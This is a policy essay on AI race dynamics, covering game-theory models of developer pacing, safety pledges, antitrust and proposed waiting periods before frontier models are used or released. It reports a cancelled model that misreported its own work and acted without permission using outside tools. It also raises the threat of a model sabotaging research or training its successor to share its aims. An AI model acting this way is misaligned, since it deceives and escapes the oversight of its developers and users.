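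None of these studies shows how a leader who is free to ignore a model would respond to its advice, but they do give governments good reason not to delegate decisions about escalation to AI. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear use. Several of those states can wait before retaliating because they keep missiles on submarines, which an enemy could not easily destroy in a first strike. States can therefore reduce the pressure to decide quickly by protecting their weapons from attack, without using AI.

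### Slow governments and fast firms

A civilian ministry may fall behind the companies it oversees, even though it has no enemy trying to destroy it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by the research group Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that this would leave the US government unable to do its job. Companies could take increasingly important actions that regulators neither understand nor supervise. They would also gain bargaining power as suppliers, because officials without expertise or systems of their own cannot easily judge a product or walk away from a contract.

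Vaintrob expects the gap between firms and government agencies to widen. Firms that use AI well earn money and experience that help them use the next model, while agencies struggle with old computers, scarce technical staff and slow purchasing. The defence department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), adoption has since accelerated, but a handful of large agencies still account for most of it.

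Waiting is also risky, because a government that falls far behind may rush to adopt AI after a crisis, when it has little time to test systems and depends on a few suppliers. Vaintrob therefore prefers steady adoption now, but warns that this could weaken oversight of AI companies, spread unsafe systems and encourage rival states to hurry. Vaintrob recommends measures such as hiring technical staff and testing systems before deploying them for high-stakes uses.

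The argument for using AI to assist regulators is convincing. If companies use AI to produce ten times as many filings, a regulator with the same staff and no AI will read a smaller share of them. The argument for delegating decisions to AI is weaker, because a regulator, unlike an army, can make the other side wait. A medicines agency does not have to judge a new drug as fast as a company can develop one, since the company cannot sell the drug without approval. Companies will lobby against such delays, and the public may go without useful products in the meantime, but the state does not have to match the firms' speed to control them.

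### Robodebt and the duties of the state

Public authorities also owe people more than companies owe their suppliers. Before an authority takes someone's money, it generally needs a legal basis, and it should give reasons, hear the person's side and offer an appeal to somebody who can change the decision. An authority that automates these decisions can save money by skipping those steps.

From 2015, Australia's national Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid welfare benefits by taking people's yearly income from tax records and spreading it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income averaged A$600 a fortnight, so the system would count A$600 as undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits. Staff had previously done more to check such mismatches with employers. Under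 Robodebt, the student would have to prove that she owed nothing, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

The government raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million before it abandoned the method in late 2019. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but officials ignored them. The software did only simple arithmetic, so a modern AI system might have noticed the flaw, but that would not have helped if officials had ignored its warning too.

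The Australian government automated these decisions to save money, not because a competitor forced it to. It could have used the same data to help staff choose which cases to investigate. People would then have checked the evidence before demanding repayment.

### How necessary AI is for each function

The evidence supports different strengths of necessity for different functions of the state, and usually a stronger case for assistance than for delegation.

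| Function | Refusing AI assistance | Refusing to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping missiles seconds before impact | A person has too little time to use advice | Can be fatal, but simple automation is enough |
| Finding and ranking targets | Costly, and perhaps fatal against an equal enemy | Costly, because people cannot search all the data |
| Approving strikes | Costly when targets move quickly | Usually affordable, except for targets that move within minutes |
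| Using nuclear weapons | Affordable | Affordable for states whose weapons can survive an attack |
| Supervising companies | Increasingly costly | Affordable while the law can make companies wait |
| Deciding on a person's benefits or taxes | Costs some money and time | Affordable, and safer when the decision is a penalty |

The military judgements are the least certain, because researchers have no records to study from a long war between two armies that both rely heavily on AI. Such a war might show that having a person approve each strike is fatal, or that rushed approvals waste weapons and kill civilians for little gain. Planners have to decide without this evidence, and the US strategy suggests that at least one major power will not wait for it.

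## Why an AI developer finds it hard to slow down alone

A handful of developers decide when the next frontier model arrives, and they compete with one another as much as their customers do. A developer that slows down alone may lose business and investment without making the world much safer, because its rivals will release their models anyway. Two economic models from autumn 2026 help show when a developer is right to fear this.

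### Customers, investors and rivals

Many customers who use AI for programming or research want the strongest model, and they can often switch supplier by changing a few lines of their own software. Suppose developers A and B each have revenue of $2 billion a month, 30 percent of it from such customers. If A holds back a finished model for two months of extra testing while B releases its own, A could lose $1.2 billion. If both hold back, neither loses those customers to the other, so how much A loses by waiting depends heavily on what B does.

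Rival releases often come close together. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra followed Fable 5.2 by eight days. The timing may be partly coincidence. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI had already slowed the September release to add safety tests.

Developers also have to pay for data centres long before the models trained there earn anything, so they need investors, who expect growth. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put off selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions".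 He seems to have expected public shareholders to make those decisions harder. But OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who want growth too.

### Two firms and a moving safety line

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves without a government. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability, A, is the total of its past speeds. Safety, X, stands for the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions. It advances at a fixed speed g, strictly between 0 and 1, so a racing firm's capability grows faster than safety does.

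Danger depends on D, the distance by which the more capable firm is ahead of safety. The hazard, λ, is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet:

λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0, and λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

Here λ₀ is a sudden jump in risk when capability passes safety, and φ(D) is the further risk added as the gap widens. A pause does not end the danger at once, because safety still has to catch up with the existing model.

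Before any catastrophe, firm i earns profit at the rate exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where Aⱼ is its rival's capability. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. The firm's expected payoff is

Vᵢ = ∫ exp(−rt) × exp(−Λₜ) × exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ) dt

The first term discounts later profits at rate r. In the second, Λₜ is the cumulative hazard up to time t, so exp(−Λₜ) is the probability that no catastrophe has happened by then. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms ignore harm to everybody else.

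As an illustration with invented values, suppose that time is measured in years, α is 0.30, β is 0.25, g is 0.5 and r is 0.10, and that the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at only 5 percent a year, because its rival's progress offsets most of the gain. If both keep capability level with safety, their profits grow at 2.5 percent a year without risk. The outcome depends on the size of the hazard.

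| Yearly hazard in the example | General condition | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 percent | λ < (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| 2.5 to 15 percent | Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 15 percent | λ > (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

"Settle into" means neither firm could do better by changing its own plan. When the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ in these conditions with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

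In this model, even a 2 percent annual risk of catastrophe adds up to an 18 percent chance within a decade. Both firms still race because the extra growth is worth more to them than the safety.

At 5 percent a year, each firm would be better off if both paced (worth about 13 years of current profit) than if both raced (worth 10). But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does better by racing too, as in the middle range of the earlier game about delegation. The firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once either has raced.

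Above 15 percent, a leader has reason to slow down even if its rival keeps racing, because avoiding the risk is worth more than the 15 points of yearly profit growth it gives up.

The pacing plan is hardest on the leading firm, which would have to give up a valuable lead by waiting while the other firm races to catch up. A firm that is behind cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends on the leader's model. Restraint is easier to begin early. Once capability is far ahead of safety, the firms keep racing even under this plan, because waiting would take too long and remain dangerous throughout.

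Faster safety progress and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain. But safety research alone may not be enough. Fudenberg and Koh find that when hazard rises in proportion to distance, firms can still get stuck in a race even if safety advances almost as fast as they do.

In the model, both firms know where the safety line is and how dangerous it is to cross, but real developers disagree on these points. If one developer estimates the hazard at 1 percent a year, it will race, which gives a rival that estimates it at 5 percent a reason to race as well.

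### Progress that rivals cannot see

Restraint is harder when developers can hide their best models. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which a rival cannot see the model. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can race unseen for the whole delay. Its rival then starts racing too, but both firms have the same top speed, so the cheater keeps its lead.

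With the invented rates above and a hazard of 5 percent a year, the formula implies that pacing can last as long as models stay hidden for less than about two years and seven months. At 3 percent, the limit is about six months, because pacing is only slightly better than racing and even a modest secret lead is tempting.

The real difficulty may be greater, because in this version of the model only publicly deployed capability earns money or creates danger. A company can also use an unreleased AI system internally, where it can cause accidents or help build its successor and so increase the company's secret lead.

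Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. This would help only if rivals learned how far each developer had got. An evaluator who reports privately to one company's board may make that company safer, but would give its competitors no reason to slow down.

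### A prize and a shared risk

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race among three developers and measures it in months. The race runs from an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

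A developer's payoff is the product of three terms:

exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (Πp + B)

H is the total hazard from all three developers over the period, and T is the number of months this developer takes. Π is a prize for commercial leadership, p is this developer's chance of winning it, and B is the value of the business it keeps even if it loses. A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the payoffs of all three.

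A head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. If three developers finish together, each has a one-in-three chance. One that finishes a year before two equally fast rivals has a 55 percent chance. A lead does not guarantee a win, because customers can switch to a later model.

Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive. Gan measures how much one more month of delay lowers the total hazard. A developer accepts the delay only if that reduction exceeds a threshold, which is far higher for a racing developer than for three developers under a common rule.

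| Part of the hurdle, in percent a month | Common rule | Racing developer |
|---|---|---|
| Money arrives later | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slowing alone cuts only a third of the hazard | 0 | 0.50 |
| Rivals become likelier to win the prize | 0 | 7.5 |
| Total | 0.25 | about 8.3 |

Under a common rule, all three developers arrive together no matter how slowly they go, so slowing down doesn't change any developer's chance of winning the prize. The hurdle therefore doesn't include the prize, even though one of them still wins it. Gan's results for several cases follow.

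| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, with speed not affecting the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

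The common rule in the last row is close to a pause in capability research. Progress continues mainly because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount. Gan chooses the rule that maximizes the developers' joint profits, so he leaves out what customers lose by waiting and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe.

If one developer adopts that tiny share alone, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. A developer that cared only about safety might think that reduction worthwhile, but its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 percent to about 1 percent. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, its rivals would finish after about 20 months, while it would finish after 69. If the prize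 is small relative to the rest of the business, Gan finds that rivals respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to limit speed would not hold, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that one sometimes can. They differ mainly because Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks the pledge, while Fudenberg and Koh let firms watch each other and respond. Real developers can respond, but only to what they can see, so the case for a voluntary pledge depends on how quickly they would detect a breach.

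Sharing research could also slow the race. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that all of them would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out. Publishing would also help foreign competitors, which the model omits.

### Where the 18 and 69 months come from

Gan assumes the 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the number of developers, taking all three from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that racing developers devote half their computing power to capability research, and then sets the importance of a head start so that they choose that share. Gan can therefore use the model to estimate how much a head start would have to matter for developers to race this fast, and how much they would slow down under a common rule.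 The model is not evidence that competition does make them race this fast, because he assumed their speed from the start.

The 69-month figure depends on the inputs. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the best common rule allows twelve times as much research and lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, and Gan's formula gives a period of about 48 months. If the period would last 36 months at full speed, the common rule lengthens it to 84.

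The model fails for some other inputs. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, or the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, developers don't choose the assumed research share, however important a head start is assumed to be. When the period is that short, each month spent with a dangerous AI model is so harmful that delay becomes less attractive.

It is also hard to say how much of the problem comes from the prize and how much from the shared risk, because the two reinforce each other and their shares depend on which is removed first. Removing the prize first eliminates 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each developer count all of the hazard it creates, removing the prize accounts for only 39 percent. The finding that racing is faster than a common rule is much more robust than any specific estimate in months.

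### Pledges and a cancelled release

Developers have promised to slow down alone if their models became too dangerous. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. The third version, in February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay development if it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

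That condition resembles Fudenberg and Koh's account, in which only the leader can lower the hazard by slowing down. But the condition leaves Anthropic's own executives to judge whether the company is leading and how large the risk is. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but that he does not believe this.

OpenAI also made its safety commitments depend on what rivals do. Its April 2025 safety framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The framework also gave less weight to the risk of models manipulating people. Outsiders can rarely tell whether such a change is commercially or technically motivated. Fortune (2025) quoted the AI researcher Oren Etzioni wondering whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, while another researcher thought the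 change reasonable because manipulation risks are hard to test for before release.

In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the pause as possibly the first public case of a developer slowing a model over its hacking abilities. OpenAI released the model a few weeks later and limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers.

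On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, at all. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, gives two reasons. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

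So a developer can cancel a release while its rivals carry on. However, OpenAI planned to work on the safety of future models that it expected to be even more capable, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later. In terms of both economic models, it gave up some revenue but did not clearly slow its development. Its commercial and safety interests also partly coincided, because customers have little use for an assistant that misreports its own work. It would be harder for a developer to cancel a dangerous model that worked exactly as customers wanted.

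### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also make developers more careful. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice can work, and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff, customers or public respect. He describes asking Anthropic's new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

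This account comes from a chief executive who has an interest in believing it, but the mechanism is plausible. Researchers are scarce, and a developer falls behind if it loses them, just as it does if it loses customers. The mechanism works best for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a safety technique or admitting outside evaluators. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it could speed up safety progress and so make pacing possible at lower levels of risk.

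Setting a good example is less promising as a way to slow development. Amodei concedes that a company does more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads, and that leading also accelerates the field. A company that slowed down would lose some of the influence meant to make others follow. He reports that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but his call for legal speed limits suggests that he doubts a good example is enough.

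### Slowing down together

Many people inside the companies also want outside help. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI. In a sentence quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, they wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks. They were asking for the ability to slow down later, which is easier to support than slowing down now. The letter is evidence that people who know the technology are worried, but it does not show that their employers would accept a limit.

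On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for developers to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. The legislators thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Such an agreement would limit every major developer and provide a way to detect cheating, both of which restraint requires in the economic models.

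What the companies signed later that month was much weaker. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the Accord, each company is to have

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
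- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The Accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Its text leaves open whether the four steps could become law. Basu reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from going faster. But the Accord could reduce risk if its audits led developers to spend more on safety. In his model, if every developer spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 54 percent, even though developers would respond by racing harder. The Accord does not require companies to publish audit results, however, so it may do little to reassure rivals about hidden progress.

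A private pact to limit the speed of AI development could break US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Customers could argue that a pact to improve products more slowly does this. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

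The subscribers' antitrust case looks weak if public statements are the only evidence. The law allows each company to decide for itself to slow down, and it allows competitors to jointly ask the government for a law that restricts them all. A signed agreement to slow down would put the companies at far greater legal risk, because the subscribers would no longer have to prove that an agreement existed.

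Antitrust law might prohibit AI developers from agreeing to slow down, even if their aim is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because competition would endanger public safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay research on pollution controls, and they settled. The carmakers were allegedly delaying a safety improvement, which is an important difference from a slowdown meant to protect the public, but the case shows that competitors cannot assume they are free to coordinate the pace of innovation.

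Courts judge many joint standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, and Gan distinguishes standards for safety or research pace from agreements on prices or output. A pact only to share safety tests would probably be easier to defend than one that limited research. The suspicion behind antitrust law is still reasonable here, because developers might welcome a slowdown that spared them the cost of competing, and a broad exemption could also let them raise prices. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

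A legal limit, such as a required waiting period before developers use a new model, would largely avoid this problem. Companies that obey a law are not making a private agreement with competitors, and a regulator can check compliance without letting companies discuss prices or share plans.

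## Waiting periods and reviews before a model is used or released

How much a legally required wait would slow AI depends on when it applies. It can come before a developer trains a model, before the developer uses the finished model to build a successor, or before the public can buy the model.

### Where a delay can apply

Suppose a developer finishes a stronger model every 150 days, and a law makes it wait 30 days before each release. Three models that would have reached customers on days 0, 150 and 300 instead arrive on days 30, 180 and 330, still 150 days apart. The developer's own researchers can use each model as soon as it is ready, so they work on the next one as fast as before. The only lasting change is that the developer stays 30 days further ahead of the public and of any rival trying to judge its progress.

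A 30-day wait before each training run would delay new models more than a wait before research use, because researchers can carry on with the previous model while they wait to use the new one. If the developer could not start on a new model until 30 days after finishing the last, models would arrive every 180 days.

The table shows where the main proposals apply. Some set a waiting period, which ends on a fixed date whatever anyone has found, while others set up a review, which ends with a decision that may be a refusal.

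| Proposal or action | Before training | Before building a successor | Before public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | At least six months | – | – |
| US executive order, June 2026 | – | – | Voluntary review of up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's policy framework, June 2026 | – | – | Government may block |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Temporary pause, as a stopgap | Perhaps nine months | – |
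| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Risk assessment; government may block | 60 to 90 days | Testing; government may block |
| Anthropic's own steps, November 2026 | At least six weeks, for one model | 14 days | Paused until safeguards improve |
| SB 27, a California bill, December 2026 | – | Length not yet set | – |

### Halts before training

The best-known call for a halt came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

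No major laboratory announced a halt and no government imposed one. Google revealed in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and in July Musk launched xAI to build his own models. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a six-month halt might have changed little for OpenAI. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November, where participants discussed testing models but did not agree to stop training them.

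A halt of a given length now delays more progress than it would have in 2023. Six months of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about 3 points at the 2023 trend and is 7 points at the current trend.

Anthropic has since voluntarily moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

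The six-week delay is 27 percent of the 153 days between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei calls it "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay happens only once, so later models will start six weeks later than they would have, and the gaps between them can stay the same. Anthropic can also keep improving models it has already pretrained.

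The transfer of staff may matter more. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others. The company's shares opened about 7 percent higher on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since other news also affects share prices, but it gives no sign that investors sell a developer's shares over a short delay.

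OpenAI also paused training its most capable models in September and disclosed this on the same day as Amodei's essay, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter about the industry.

### Reviews before release

President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI applies much later in a model's life. It set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that Amodei wanted the order to make testing mandatory.

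Anthropic's framework, published the same month alongside Amodei's essay on AI policy, would let the government block or deter a dangerous deployment, with penalties tied to the developer's worldwide revenue. It would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if their developers earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The framework lists automated AI research as one of four catastrophic risks, but a company can automate its research without deploying anything to the public.

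The government ordered Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market within weeks of its launch, so its "voluntary" approach is less hands-off than it sounds. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a new Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They think it would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. Two rival House bills would also create a regulator that could block dangerous models.

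It makes sense to review a model before release when the danger comes from customers. A model that would help an amateur build a biological weapon does far less harm while only its developer can use it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently held back new frontier models because the filters that catch misuse were not good enough. But a release review does nothing about a model that thieves copy from the developer's servers, that breaks into other computers during testing, or that helps to build something stronger. Anthropic also restricted its own employees' use of a frontier model for a while as it strengthened its monitoring, so it evidently thinks some risks begin before release.

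### Amodei's five principles

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He added that progress "will still seem fast". His November essay developed this into an outline for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises the outline's five principles.

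1. Developers would assess the risks every time they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee, much as bank examiners do.
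4. Developers would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless their safety and security had improved to match.

Only the fourth principle sets a waiting period. In June Anthropic's framework concentrated on deployment, but by November Amodei wanted the government to be able to step in before training starts. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, and that this is the essay's most far-reaching idea. He is probably right, because a refusal can last much longer than 90 days. An official could also abuse that power to punish a company, so Amodei asks for a defined administrative process.

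Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader does have an interest in a rule that keeps every developer in its current position. But Amodei's fourth principle might instead put the leader at a disadvantage, depending on what "significantly more capable" means. If it means more capable than any existing model, the leader will have to wait while a rival that is catching up can use each new model immediately. If it means more capable than the developer's own last model, both will have to wait.

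### What 14, 60 or 90 days would change

Anthropic is trying a shorter version of the proposal by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but work on safety and security can go ahead. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

According to *The Straits Times*, commercial pressure explains the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only after a much longer wait, perhaps nine months from the end of its training.

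None of these waits would lengthen the time between models by its full length, because the previous model keeps working. Researchers lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. Suppose the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did. In a wait of W days, researchers with the old model do what would have taken W/s days with the new one, so the wait sets them back by

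W × (1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, a 90-day wait before researchers can use it adds 90 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 15 days to the time needed to build the next model. The table shows the same calculation for each wait, assuming that every model would take 153 days to build if researchers could always use the newest one.

| Wait | Share of a 153-day gap | Index points gained in that time, at trend | Delay if each model speeds research by 20 percent | Delay if each model doubles its speed |
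|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 0.5 | 2 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 39% | 2.3 | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 59% | 3.5 | 15 days | 45 days |
| Nine months | 179% | 10.5 | 44 days | 137 days |

At nine months and a 20 percent speed-up, the formula slightly overstates the delay, so the table gives the exact result. With those values, researchers would spend part of their time with a model two generations old and would never use the newest one.

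The speed-ups are hypothetical, but there is some evidence of the real one's size. In November the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Older models must provide some of that help, so losing only the newest model should slow development less than losing all AI help. If so, the assumption that each new model doubles the speed of development is too high for now, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delays its next model by less than a week. That delay is short enough for Anthropic to adopt the wait alone, but it also means the wait barely slows the company down.

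The same wait will have a larger effect if AI systems take over more of the research. If a new model made research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait before using it would delay research by 81 days, because the work done during the wait would have taken only nine days with the model. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because the rule has the most effect when progress is most dangerously fast. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should also find the rule easier to accept, since it would change little if they are right.

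Apart from the delay itself, a wait gives testers time to check a model before it helps to build its successor. A model doing that work could sabotage the research or train the successor to share its own aims. Even two weeks gives testers a chance to find such behaviour, although some faults will take longer to show. If the developer can sell the model during the wait, the public will also see what it can do before the developer's researchers put it to work, which the AI Futures Project thinks would help society to respond.

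### California's SB 27

California legislators introduced a group of AI bills on 7 December 2026. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a review of two of the other bills, identifies SB 11 as the one that would impose an outright moratorium. SB 27, state senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is less drastic. It combines a waiting period with a cap on research compute, but does not yet specify how long the wait would be.

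Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain the bill's terms in *Analyzing SB 27*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. The waiting period would begin on 1 April 2027 for developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

The waiting period runs from the developer's last change to the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. During this period, the developer may train the model further, test it, sell it and use it for safety and security. It may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models. Because every change to the weights restarts the waiting period, a developer that wanted to use a model for research would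 have to stop updating that version.

Lifland and colleagues worry that the penalties are too weak. Only the state's attorney general could enforce them, and the maximum fine for each violation would be $1 million a day or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves the percentage blank too, and that number matters almost as much as the length of the wait. At $1 million a day, the developer from the earlier example, with revenue of $2 billion a month, would pay at most $90 million for breaking the rule for 90 days, which is less than a day and a half of revenue. If the legislature set the percentage at 0.1%, the maximum fine would be $24 million a day, or about $2.2 billion over the same period.

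The bill may also come too late to do what its supporters want. One member of the AI Futures Project thinks there is about an even chance that AI systems will surpass human AI researchers by May 2027, and his colleagues expect this later that year. If so, even a waiting period that began on time in April would leave little margin. Lifland and colleagues think the whole bill might gain a year or so, an estimate they call quite optimistic. A draft bill in Congress would override state rules on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Its supporters have not formally introduced it, and Amodei opposes overriding the states in this way.

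Some employees of the companies that the bill would bind support it. Mowshowitz lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those who welcomed it, though one OpenAI employee had doubts about the compute cap. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, as saying that companies neglect basic safety practices because they "are not willing to risk falling behind". This is an argument for a rule that applies to all of them, although Adler is campaigning for the bill.

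### Smaller models and outside researchers

The waiting period in SB 27 covers only models above 10²⁵ operations, so a developer could do its research with smaller ones. Lifland and colleagues consider this one of the bill's two main weaknesses. They argue that, because training methods improve so quickly, a new small model can probably already beat large models old enough to have completed a wait of several months.

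The loophole matters more the longer the wait is. During a 14-day wait, the alternative to the newest model is the previous flagship, which a small model will struggle to match. The alternative is much weaker during a nine-month wait, so the small model looks attractive. A long official wait could therefore be much shorter in practice.

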